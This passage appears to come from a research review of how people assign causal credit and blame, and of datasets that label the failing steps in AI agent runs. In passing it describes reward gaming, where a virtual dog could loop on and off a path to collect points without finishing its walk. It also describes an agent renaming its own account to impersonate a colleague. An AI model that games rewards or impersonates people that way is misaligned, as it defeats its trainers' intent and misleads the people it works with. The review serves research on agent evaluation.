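They tested the new formula by asking 40 people to judge a different team. This team succeeded only if the fourth player did, along with either the third player or both of the first two. When everyone fails, the original formula gives the third and fourth players a responsibility of 1/2 each, and the new one raises the fourth player's to 0.6. Participants' average blame, on a 21-point scale, was 15.35 for the third player and 19.25 for the fourth. However, the third player's blame dropped to 11.87 when one of the first two succeeded, which neither formula predicts.

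The Shapley value divides a fixed total among the players, but participants did not treat blame that way. In that last experiment, their blame ratings for the four players added up to about three times the maximum for one player. However, each player had a separate slider, so nothing encouraged participants to think in shares. Asking them to divide 100 points among the players might have produced ratings closer to Shapley values.

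### How important someone seemed beforehand

If several bystanders watch an attack and one helper would have been enough, each bystander's inaction is a but-for cause of the harm, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, however large the crowd. Yet people feel less responsible in a crowd than alone. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain this by distinguishing pivotality, which is how close a contribution came to making the difference given what everyone did, from criticality, which is how important the person seemed before anyone acted.

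A simple rule for estimating criticality gives an indispensable member 1 and divides 1 equally among substitutes. In the Redundant run, the calculation would get 1 and each lookup 1/2. The rule's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the criticality ratings of 40 online participants. A more obvious measure, the probability that a member will be pivotal, correlated at only 0.62.

The same people then judged how responsible a player was for the team's result. In one set of cases, the team's rule stayed the same, so the player's criticality did too. The average rating was 48 when two changes would have made the player pivotal, 58 when one would have, and 82 or 90 when the player already was. In another pair of cases, the player's degree was 1/2 both times, but the rating was 25 when the player was less critical and 66 when more critical.

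People's judgments of responsibility can be the reverse of what Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, each member is pivotal and the formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed all four to succeed, it gives each only 1/4. Participants held a team member more responsible in the second case.

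| Predictor of responsibility ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 |
| Degree of responsibility alone | 0.77 |
| Criticality and the but-for test | 0.89 |
| Criticality and degree of responsibility | 0.90 |

Adding criticality greatly improved the fit. Replacing the but-for test with degrees of responsibility hardly improved it, because the two gave very similar predictions for the cases chosen. The better evidence for degrees of responsibility is that people who weren't pivotal still got ratings of 48 and 58, although the but-for test alone would give them nothing.

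Players with a degree of 1 didn't all get the same rating either. Average blame was 84 for a pivotal player who would have stopped being pivotal after one change, and 95 for one who would have stopped only after three. In an earlier game, teams had to estimate the number of triangles in a figure, and in one version every member had to come within 2 of the right answer. A player who was off by 4 got more blame than one who was off by 3, although both had failed. A yes-or-no variable for each step doesn't record how far off it was.

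Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, later found that people judge how critical a player is to a team by anticipating credit for success, and disregard possible failures. If two players each have a 50% chance of succeeding, each is equally likely to be pivotal whether the team needs both successes or just one. But each player is indispensable to every win if the team needs both, and to only one of the three ways to win if it needs one. People rate the player as more critical when the team needs both.

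People also consider how easily a contributor could have been replaced. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where building a ship takes a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor. All three contribute equally, but people hold the tailor more responsible if the village has few other tailors. Their model equates responsibility with the probability that the outcome would have been different if someone else had needed to step in, and it predicted judgments well in three experiments. Taken literally, the model assigns no responsibility to the database lookup in the Backup run, because the encyclopedia would certainly have replaced it. This agrees with replay but not with the Halpern-Pearl definitions.

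### First and last

The steps of a run happen in order, unlike the dishes in the cooking show. Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened:

credit = chance of the outcome after the event − chance before it

Spellman's proposal is very close to rewarding an agent for changes in its expected return, as Sutton's method and RUDDER do. In the Redundant run, it gives the same credits as RUDDER with a perfect predictor. But it describes human judgment, so the relevant probabilities are the ones people believe.

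How much each event changes the probability of the outcome can explain why people sometimes favour the last event and sometimes the first. Suppose two people win a prize if their coins match. The first toss leaves their chance at 50%, and the second determines whether they win. But in a chain of causes, the first event may make all the others likely, so it changes the probability most. Spellman found both patterns in four experiments with college students. *Relative importance of prior and immediate events* had already reported a preference for the first event: 170 undergraduates thought that team members who started solving a problem contributed more to the result than those who finished.

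Preemption is a problem for this account. If someone takes a fatal dose of poison and then dies in a car crash, people name the crash as the cause of death. Yet the poison had already made death almost certain, so the crash barely changed the probability of death.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested how people judge a contribution made after the outcome is already certain. Their 41 participants judged teams of three athletes who performed one after another and scored up to 10 points each. A team needed 15 points to qualify, so the third athlete's score couldn't change the result if the first two had together scored 4 or less, which guaranteed failure, or 15 or more, which guaranteed success.

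To rule out the effects of performance, the researchers included teams whose three members all got the same score. The table shows how the third athlete's rating, on a scale of 0 to 10, differed from the average of the other two.

| | Result still open | Result already certain |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for a loss | +0.11 | −1.97 |
| Credit for a win | −0.71 | −2.79 |

A second experiment weakens this apparently strong support for Spellman. The researchers told 78 other people that the athletes didn't know their teammates' scores, and the discount for identical scores disappeared. These participants still saw the scores one at a time, and their estimates of the team's chances were no different from those in the first experiment. If people were judging only the change in probability, the discount should have remained. Participants in the first experiment seem instead to have made allowance for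 an athlete who knew that the result was settled and had no reason to try.

An athlete's performance affected credit and blame even when the result was certain and the athlete knew it. Participants blamed high scorers less than low scorers for a certain loss and gave them more credit for a certain win. Gerstenberg and Lagnado argue that this is reasonable because a good performance shows that the athlete could have made the difference in a closer contest.

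The effect of order also depends on how events combine. In five experiments with 5,507 participants, people were more inclined to say that the later of two events caused an outcome when the outcome required both, as when they credit the last basket of a game rather than the first. When either event was enough, they favoured the earlier one. Both patterns can arise because people more readily imagine the later event turning out differently. Without the later event, an outcome that needed both would not have happened, while an outcome that needed only one would have depended on the earlier event.

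Asking participants to imagine a different earlier event weakened this pattern, and asking them to imagine a different recent one strengthened it. Reviewers might therefore blame different steps depending on whether they read a log from the beginning or from the end.

### Norms and imagined alternatives

Two cars collide at an intersection. The accident would not have happened without both of them there, but if one driver ran a red light, people say that driver caused it. *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* cites extensive evidence that people tend to select the factor that violated a norm as the cause. Norms in this sense include rules, what usually happens, and what a thing is designed to do.

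*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) explains the effect by how readily people imagine each possibility. People easily imagine the driver stopping at the red light, in which case the accident doesn't happen. They are less likely to imagine the other driver stopping at a green light.

However, people sometimes give more credit to a normal event than an abnormal one. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, a man draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar if the first is green and the second is blue. The experiment varied how common these balls were. Participants gave the green ball more causal credit when it was rare and the blue one was common. When either ball was enough to win, they gave the green ball more credit when it was common and the blue one was rare.

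Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of situations by normality doesn't predict this reversal. When either ball is enough, the situation that shows each draw to be a cause is the same one, where both draws fail, so its normality can't make one draw more of a cause than the other.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, offer a model that does predict the reversal:

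1. Imagine many versions of what happened. In each version, every event keeps its actual value with probability s. Otherwise, draw it again according to how likely it was in the first place.
2. Work out the outcome in each version.
3. Measure the correlation between the event and the outcome across all the versions.

The third step applies to simple cases like these, where the candidate causes are independent of one another. The best fit to their experiments was s = 0.73. With that value, an event that actually happened, but had only a 5% chance beforehand, happens in about 74% of the imagined versions (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.05).

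In a game used to test the model, a player draws one ball from each of three urns and needs at least two coloured balls to win. The chances of drawing a coloured ball from the urns were 5%, 50% and 95%. One group of 191 people saw a player draw three coloured balls. Another group of 197 saw the player draw no coloured ball from the 95% urn but win with the other two. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that the player won because of each coloured ball.

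| Chance of a coloured ball | All three coloured | Easiest urn missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.52 | 7.65 |
| 50% | 6.52 | 6.36 |
| 95% | 5.12 | not coloured |

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives every draw in the first group a degree of 1/2 and both coloured draws in the second group a degree of 1. It doesn't account for how likely each draw was, so it can't explain the differences within either column. The sampling model predicts that the middle (50%) urn will rank highest in the first group and the hard (5%) urn in the second. In most imagined versions close to the first case, the easy urn succeeds and the hard one is the most likely to fail, so winning often depends on the middle urn. If the easy urn has actually failed, the player usually needs both of the others, and winning depends most on the hard one because it is less likely to succeed.

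The same model fitted the team experiments slightly better than the combination of criticality and pivotality did. For the Redundant run, if each step succeeds half the time, the model assigns about 0.94 to the calculation and about 0.11 to each lookup. Their degrees of responsibility, 1 and 1/2, are much closer together.

People also judge combinations of events as units. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) used the same three urns and asked 356 participants about both single draws and pairs of draws. Participants gave the 5% and 95% draws similar ratings individually, but they rated the 50% and 95% draws together higher than the 5% and 50% draws together. Adding or averaging the individual ratings would have given the two pairs similar scores. Adding up annotators' scores for individual steps may therefore misrepresent what they think of the steps as a group.

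These models work best in games with clear rules. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students about four mouse hormones, some of which usually but not always caused others. The students clearly took account of what had actually happened to each mouse, but none of the sampling models predicted the full range of their judgments. Agent runs have longer chains and less obvious rules, so there is little reason to expect the models to fit them better.

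*Looking back to plan ahead* suggests that people judge what caused past outcomes as a shortcut for finding actions that will be effective in future. If so, their causal judgments already mix what happened in one case with what would be useful to do in others.

### People who train agents

A trainer who scores an agent's actions may intend the scores as rewards to collect or as messages that an action was right or wrong. Suppose a trainer gives a virtual dog 2 points for stepping onto a path and −1 for stepping onto the grass. These scores are clear as messages, but a dog that tries to maximize its points can gain 1 point every time it steps off the path and back on, so it has no reason to finish the walk.

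In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ran three sets of experiments to test whether people use feedback as communication or as reinforcement, and found a strong tendency towards communication. MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, in which trainers praised or criticized the same move depending on how the dog had behaved before, also suggests that a score is a comment on behaviour. If a program sums these scores into a return, an agent that starts badly and improves can get a higher return than one that does well throughout.

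Preferences between runs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step it takes until it reaches its charger. In one clip it takes two steps towards the charger, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model that Christiano and colleagues used predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But the robot in the second clip needs four more steps than the other to finish. Its regret, the expected return it lost through its decisions, is 4, while the first robot's is 0. If we put regret into the same formula, with less regret counting as better, it predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

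In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that regret predicted people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did. The reward functions they learned by assuming regret also produced behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. However, a training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that people can learn to apply either standard.

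A person who judges by regret may prefer a run of sensible decisions that failed through bad luck to one that succeeded through good luck. Software that assumes the person was judging by results will then infer that the failed run earned more reward.

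## Which steps do annotators mark in agent runs?

Several research groups have asked people to read the logs of AI agents and mark the steps that went wrong. The marks depend heavily on the instructions. Suppose an agent has to find a town's population density and gets it wrong:

1. It opens the page of another town with the same name.
2. It notices the mistake and opens the right page.
3. It copies the population of the county instead of the town.
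4. It checks the figure against the page, as its instructions require, and approves it.
5. It divides the figure by the town's area.
6. It reports the result.

| Instruction to the annotator | Steps to mark |
|---|---|
| Mark the first wrong step | 1 |
| Mark every wrong step | 1, 3, 4 |
| Mark every wrong step that the agent didn't correct and that contributed to the failure | 3, 4 |
| Trace the wrong answer back to the mistake it came from | 3 |
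| Mark the step that missed a planned chance to recover | 4 |

Researchers have used all five instructions in some form.

### From the first mistake to the critical one

Labelling single steps became common in work on mathematics. PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions written by a language model. The labellers rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. ProcessBench, a later test, measures whether models can find the earliest wrong step of a solution or confirm that there is none. Looking for the first mistake suits a written proof, because later lines usually build on earlier ones, and after a mistake it is unclear what a correct next line would be.

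Agents, however, often repair their mistakes. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs, each already labelled with one critical error. They found 381 mistakes, about 7.6 per run. Of the 331 that weren't critical, the agent later repaired 61.9%, another 6.6% had no later effect, and 31.4% persisted until the end of the run. The first mistake in a run is therefore often harmless. Labelling only the critical error also leaves out an average of about 2.5 other mistakes per run that the agent never repaired.

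These percentages are rough. Qi and colleagues say they kept a label for a mistake's outcome only when all three annotators agreed, but their figures cover all 331 mistakes, and the agreement they report is far from unanimous.

### Who&When

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset with the best-known labels for agent failures. It contains 184 failed runs of 127 systems, most of which have several language-model agents with different roles that take turns. The tasks were questions that require web searches, reading files or calculation. A program assembled the team of agents for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with fixed roles, and have up to 130 steps.

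The dataset's central idea is the decisive error. A mistake at step t is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded under the following change:

1. Keep all the steps before t as they were.
2. Replace the action at t with a correct one.
3. Adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness".

If a run has several decisive errors, the label goes to the earliest.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent responsible, the step and the reason, and noted whether they were sure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed those until everyone agreed. Each expert then checked some of another's work. The whole process took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. Because only one expert labelled each log at first, the dataset has no measure of how often two people would independently choose the same step. Zhang, Yin and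 colleagues report disagreement rates only for the labels the experts were unsure about.

### Does the definition pick out more than the first mistake?

The third part of the definition causes a problem because it means the label always goes to the first mistake in a failed run, assuming that an agent can complete the task by doing everything correctly. All the steps before the first mistake were correct, and the definition lets us correct that mistake and make every later step correct too. No mistakes then remain, so the run succeeds. This makes the first mistake decisive, and the label goes to the earliest decisive error.

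In the population example, step 1 is the decisive error under this definition, even though the agent corrected the mistake immediately. Asking what would have happened leads to the same step as the instruction "mark the first wrong step", unless even a flawless run would have failed. In that case, the run has no decisive error.

We could instead correct one step and replay the run from there, letting the agent continue on its own. Correcting step 1 then makes no difference, because the agent still copies the wrong population. Correcting step 3 leads to the right answer. This test fits most people's idea of a decisive error better, but it fails when there are two independent mistakes. If the agent also divides the area by the population instead of the other way round, correcting either mistake alone still leaves a wrong answer, so neither is decisive. The failure is overdetermined, and the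 modified Halpern-Pearl definition would treat the two mistakes as a joint cause, which a dataset with one label per run can't record.

The experts' written guidelines tell the annotator to choose the one agent most directly responsible, and then a step at which that agent made a mistake. If several agents made mistakes, the annotator chooses the one whose mistake was most serious. Annotators must name an agent even when none made an obvious mistake. The guidelines don't mention the formal definition, which can select a different step. If a search agent makes a small mistake at step 2 and a programming agent makes a serious one at step 7, the formal definition selects step 2, but the guidelines lead to step 7.

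Qi and colleagues use almost the same definition for their dataset, TrajErrBench, and also let the rest of the run "unfold correctly" after the correction. Under this definition, annotators could choose a mistake that the agent later repaired, but the annotation guidelines exclude such mistakes. The annotators followed the guidelines, which make more sense.

### Tracing back from the failure

Annotators can also work backwards from the end of the run. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method to label thousands of runs by programming agents. The annotator starts from the failing test, finds the step that produced the error, and asks which earlier decision led to that step. The annotator repeats this until the earlier steps contain no error or are unrelated to the failure. The annotators had the reference solution and could enter the agent's software environment to check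 doubtful cases.

This method directs attention to mistakes with a recorded connection to the failure, so it would skip step 1 in the population example. But a chain of recorded connections can lead back to a step that made no difference, as with the patient who had two doctors. Suppose an agent installs the wrong version of a library, gets an error, and writes its own replacement code, which contains a bug. The chain leads from the failed test back to the installation. If the right version has the same bug, the test would have failed even if the agent had installed it.

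Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave annotators similar instructions in *CUADebug* for 204 failed runs of agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Annotators traced each failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new error, ignoring steps that only inherited an older one. They also had to cite evidence, such as a wrongly selected button, and say what the agent should have done instead. Stating the alternative makes the causal claim specific enough to test.

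### Missed chances to recover

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the first step after which every feasible continuation fails. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs.

Taken literally, this often selects a very late step. An agent that has copied the wrong population could still notice its mistake just before it answers, so failure isn't inevitable until then. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering each agent's role. If a later agent is supposed to check for an error and misses it, they blame that agent instead, which moves the label in the population example from step 3 to step 4.

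This rule depends on a norm as well as on causes. Both the copying and the careless check were necessary for the wrong answer, and the annotator chooses between them by asking whose job it was to prevent that answer. Halpern and Hitchcock single out the assigned doctor's omission in much the same way, with a ranking based on what ought to happen. The rule is useful for finding weak checks, but a label at step 3 would be more useful to someone who wants to improve the copying.

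TraceElephant also records what each agent could see, which Who&When mostly leaves out. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers can't reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone. For example, an agent that ignores a page and an agent that never received it can produce identical outputs. A language model found the labelled step in TraceElephant runs 17% of the time when given only the agents' outputs, and 30% of the time when also given their inputs and other background information.

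### Marking every step

Annotators can judge every step in a run instead of choosing one. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to do this for the 289 runs in their dataset, MP-Bench. The experts worked independently for a total of about 346 hours. For each incorrect step, they explained the failure and described what the agent should have done.

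In and colleagues call the marked steps "failure-inducing", but under their guide annotators judge only whether each action was correct. An annotator who followed it would mark step 1 in the population example, even though that step induced no failure. The labels therefore show where experts saw mistakes and are only indirect evidence of what caused the outcome.

The experts often disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that any two experts disagreed, on average, on 56% of the marked steps, and the paper reports disagreement of up to about 60%. These percentages leave out steps that nobody marked, on which all three agreed.

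In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several reasonable explanations. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code. The two may agree about causes, both accepting that a web search would have saved the run, and still disagree about whether skipping it was a mistake. Other disagreements may have a simpler explanation, such as an expert overlooking an error in a long log. Showing each expert the others' reasons and asking which marks they accept would help to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

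Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, use a narrower instruction. A step counts as "failure-contributing" if it was wrong given what came before, the agent didn't correct it later, and it contributed to the failure. They don't require that correcting this step alone would have prevented the failure, both because several errors often combine to cause a failure and because annotators can't obtain an ideal replacement action or regenerate the rest of the run.

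This definition handles the run with two independent mistakes, because the annotator can mark both. But "contributed to the failure" is still a causal condition, and the definition includes no test for it. If a wrong figure passes through three steps before it reaches the answer, annotators have to decide for themselves which of those steps contributed.

### Do models find the same steps?

In the original Who&When tests, the best methods identified the labelled agent 53.5% of the time but the labelled step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models do better. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the labelled step in 46.8% of the short runs and 27.6% of the runs from the hand-built system.

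In and colleagues attribute the low scores in the original tests to the single label, because other reasonable answers count as wrong. They asked each model three times which steps were mistakes and ranked the steps by how often it named them. They compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step, using a score that is higher when the steps marked by the most experts are near the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system's runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings.

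This shows that models and experts notice many of the same mistakes, but not that either can identify causes, because the experts were asked only about correctness. The scores also aren't comparable with the Who&When percentages, since a ranking gets partial credit for including some of the right steps.

### Where an error starts and where it becomes decisive

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the error's origin, the earliest step with a deviation that led to the failure. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then waited 81 turns for a reply, until the run ended.

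The origin is the decision to rename the account instead of looking for Alex in the directory. The agent could still have saved the run by sending the message to the right person, or by checking the recipient after a few turns of waiting. Someone who wants to prevent such runs might change any of these steps, but only a change at the origin would also have prevented the damage to the account.

Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude read 95 failed runs in full and record where each error originated. For 88 of the runs, they could compare this origin with the step that human experts had marked as decisive in Who&When. The origin came before the marked step in 37 of the 88.

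They explain that the two labels answer different questions. But under the formal definition in Who&When, an agent's first mistake is always decisive, so the experts should have labeled a mistake at the origin as decisive. The mismatch between the labels suggests that the experts followed their guidelines or their intuition instead of this definition. Claude may also have placed some origins too early, and some origins may not have been agents' mistakes, since an error can start with faulty instructions or a broken tool.

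The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Under the TraceElephant rule, many of these failures could count against a later agent if checking was that agent's job.

Some failures had nothing to do with the agents' last decisions. In Who&When, 26 of the hand-built system's 58 runs ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, according to a text search of the raw logs. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Labels that must name an agent can't represent this kind of failure. It is also unclear whether correcting the marked step would have kept the filter from stopping the agent.

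### How much do annotators agree?

Most of these datasets report either kappa or alpha, two measures of agreement beyond what we would expect by chance. In general,

agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In a long agent run, two people rarely choose the same step by chance, so kappa is close to the plain rate of agreement.

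| Dataset | Agreement on the marked step | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TraceElephant | alpha 0.64 (0.72 for the agent) | First round, before discussion |
| CodeTracer | kappa 0.73 | 15% of runs; the researchers were the annotators |
| CUADebug | 85.8% exact matches | Annotators could see a program's diagnosis |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | kappa 0.91 | Annotators saw three models' suggestions |
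| TrajErrBench, programming | kappa 0.674 | Same, without the 24 runs on which no two annotators agreed |
| MP-Bench | Disagreement on up to about 60% of marked steps | Annotators judged every step independently |

The figure of 0.674 overstates how often the annotators agreed. Three annotators labelled 110 programming runs, and Qi and colleagues kept the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. In those 86 runs, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Across all 110 runs, the rate was 52%. All three annotators chose the same step in about 43 of the 110 runs.

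Suggestions from a program can also increase agreement, because annotators who see the same suggestion may all accept it. In the customer-service runs, the three models' suggestions matched the final human label 53% to 77% of the time. This doesn't prove that the suggestions influenced anyone, since good annotators and good models should often agree. But because the annotators saw suggestions, the 0.91 doesn't measure how much people would agree unaided. TraceElephant divided the runs among the annotators in the first round and doesn't report how many runs more than one person labelled, so it is hard to know how much data the alpha values are based on.

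A shared convention can raise agreement without making the labels better at identifying causes. If everybody marked the last step of every run, agreement would be perfect, but the labels would carry no information about causes. The rule of marking the earliest error can have a milder effect of this kind. Suppose two annotators both see mistakes at steps 3 and 4, but one thinks the copying mattered most and the other thinks the careless check did. Under the rule, both mark step 3, so the agreement statistics don't reflect their disagreement about the cause.

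The results from Qi and colleagues fit this explanation. When annotators judged every step of the 50 failed runs, kappa was 0.538 for whether a step was a mistake and 0.378 for what happened to the mistake later. Kappa was higher for the critical error in a run, at 0.91 and 0.674, even though finding it requires both judgments. The comparison is only suggestive, because the runs were different and the annotators of the 50 runs had no suggestions from models. Still, people seem to agree more about which single step to name than about what the individual mistakes did.

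High agreement is still useful for comparing methods with consistent labels. To find out whether the labelled steps changed the outcome, researchers need to rerun the agents with those steps corrected. A fixed labelling convention may also let a program guess the labels from the steps' positions alone.

### Blame labels and credit labels

The critical-error labels in these datasets mark the steps to blame for failures, and reversing them doesn't show which steps deserve credit. In the population example, step 2 repaired a mistake and step 5 was a correct calculation, but both are unmarked, just as a polite remark would be. A trainer who penalized only the marked steps would avoid punishing good work but still wouldn't know which steps to encourage.

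Li, Yao and colleagues also labelled successful runs. Their annotators marked two kinds of steps that they considered not to have contributed:

- Redundant steps, whose effects earlier steps had already achieved, such as reading the same file again.
- Trial-and-error steps, which the agent later reversed or replaced, such as a wrong fix that it overwrote with the right one.

These labels mark wasted effort, so they identify steps that may not deserve credit without measuring how much the other steps deserve. They can also mark a step as wasted when it contributed to the success. An unsuccessful fix may show the agent where the bug isn't and so lead it to the right fix. If the agent wouldn't have found the solution otherwise, the unsuccessful fix was a but-for cause of the success, even though none of it remains in the final program.

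Like advantage, the label for redundant steps depends on the order of the steps. In the Redundant run, an annotator following these instructions would probably mark the encyclopedia lookup as redundant, but would mark the database lookup instead if the agent had done it second. The label also doesn't reflect the value of double-checking a figure that might have been wrong.

Even so, such labels could improve on giving every step in a run the same credit. Using their own tool, Li, Yao and colleagues classified 22% of steps in successful runs and 40% of steps in unsuccessful runs as ineffective. If these figures are roughly right, rewarding every step of a successful run encourages some wasted work, and penalizing every step of a failed run mostly punishes steps that were useful or correct.

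Yeh and colleagues train a small model on 100 successful runs, without step labels, to predict how a successful run normally develops. They then flag the steps in a failed run that depart most from the prediction. This avoids the cost of annotation, but it treats everything in a successful run as normal, including wasted steps. It can also flag a good step because it is unusual, such as a clever way around a broken website.

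People could label credit directly, but they would need different instructions. An annotator can look for mistakes in a failed run, but most steps in a successful run may be correct, so correctness does little to separate the steps that mattered from those that didn't. PRM800K's positive step labels mean that a step is sound, not that the answer depended on it. For the Backup run, the instructions would have to specify whether the database lookup gets credit for supplying the figure or loses it because the agent had another way to succeed.

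## Do the marked steps change the outcome when the run is replayed?

In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) corrected the marked steps in a sample of failed runs by programming agents, restarted the agents from there, and found that the correction worked every time.

The RootSE dataset contains 102 failed runs, averaging about 52 steps each. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest decisive error in every run, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. Under their guideline, a wrong idea counted as an error only once the agent had committed to it, not while the agent was still considering it. Before any discussion, the two annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78.

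They then picked 30 runs at random and, without consulting the reference solution, wrote a correction for each marked step, either new code or a new plan. The agent resumed from the corrected step, with the earlier steps unchanged, and completed all 30 tasks. If only 90% of the labels could pass this test, a random sample of 30 would all pass just 4% of the time.

Wang, Xie and Huo report no control in which the agent restarts from the same step without a correction. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the result, because an agent that succeeded in half of its uncorrected restarts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

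A more serious gap is that the annotators didn't correct any other steps for comparison. Suppose an agent misunderstands a bug at step 10 and writes the wrong fix at step 40. Correcting either step might save the run, and so might giving the agent a good plan at step 5, where it had done nothing wrong. Wang, Xie and Huo say only that recovery supports placing the marked step on a causal path to the failure, and they caution that it doesn't prove the step was the unique cause.

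The runs were also unusually well suited to a single label. The researchers started with 500 and removed 136 because the task was ambiguous or the tests checked for something the task didn't mention. Of the remaining 364, they kept only the 102 with exactly one failing test. Runs that fail several tests are more likely to contain several independent mistakes, in which case correcting one step wouldn't be enough.

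### Failures without a point of no return

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to find the decisive step instead of asking people to mark it. In their dataset, SILENT-Bench, agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. A run succeeds if the company's database ends in the right state, and each task comes with a reference list of changes that produce this state. A program checks after each step of a failed run whether the reference changes would still produce the right state. The decisive step is the first one after which they wouldn't. No agent continues the run, so the result doesn't depend on whether the agent would have recovered.

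Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step, which Naagarajan and Streif call a harmful action. Cancelling the wrong booking could be a harmful action if none of the reference changes restores it. The other 530 failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped while the goal could still be reached. In one, the agent looked up a customer's details, then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

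These omissions still had causes. An omission here means only that none of the agent's actions ruled out success. Copying the wrong population figure, for example, didn't rule out success, but the answer would have been right if the agent had copied the right one. An agent can also make an obvious mistake that leaves the database unchanged. One retail agent invented an order number, got an error message and soon gave up, although the reference changes would still have worked.

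When an agent fails by omission, a theory of actual causation tends to give too many causes rather than none. Suppose a task requires one change to the database, and the agent takes four other steps and stops. If it could have made the change at any of those steps, each of them is a but-for cause of the failure, like each doctor's inaction in Halpern and Pearl's hospital example. Choosing one step requires a further rule. Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, which is either the handover to a human or the last time it used a tool. We could equally well choose the first point where the agent had all the information it needed.

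A harmful action, however, may not be a but-for cause. An agent that cancels the wrong booking might have given up later without finishing the task, in which case the run would have failed even without the cancellation. The database check can't detect this, because it applies the reference changes instead of letting the agent continue.

How often failures have a verified decisive step depends on the task and the agent:

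| Task and agent | Failures | Share with a verified decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customers, Llama 8B | 154 | 36.4% |
| Retail customers, Llama 8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| Newer retail test, GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| Newer telecom test, GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| Programming, CoderForge 32B | 198 | 7.6% |

Among five agents doing the same kind of airline task, the share ranged from 0% to 35.3%. The share also depends on the criterion. For programming, Naagarajan and Streif applied the reference repair after each step and reran the tests, which gave a share of 7.6%. When they checked only whether the reference patch could still be applied to the agent's files, the share rose to 52.4%.

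### Matching the labels without finding the cause

In SILENT-Bench, most labels mark the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right 67% of the time on one set of airline runs, 88% on another and 96% on a set of retail runs. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that their labelling rule is partly responsible for this. When they kept only failures with a verified decisive step, 38 in this test, the best of three fixed rules (always the first, middle or last step) was right 44.2% of the time, compared with an expected 42.5% for random guessing.

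Human labels can also be partly predictable from position. In the Who&When runs by automatically assembled teams, always guessing the second step matches the human label 26.0% of the time. The best method in the original Who&When tests scored 25.4% on these runs. Later systems have reached up to 51.6%, so reading the log does improve on guessing by position.

Some datasets avoid human judgment by injecting an error at a step the researchers choose, so they know where the error began. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the injected step can be easy to recognize without following the run. In part of the Who&When Pro dataset, a simple classifier processed the agent's reasoning at each step separately, without the task or the other steps. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95.2% of another agent's runs. GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found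 it in 58.8% of the first agent's runs.

In the first agent's logs, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning correctly identified the error in 310 of 311 runs. Language models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, compared with at most 9 points for models without this training.

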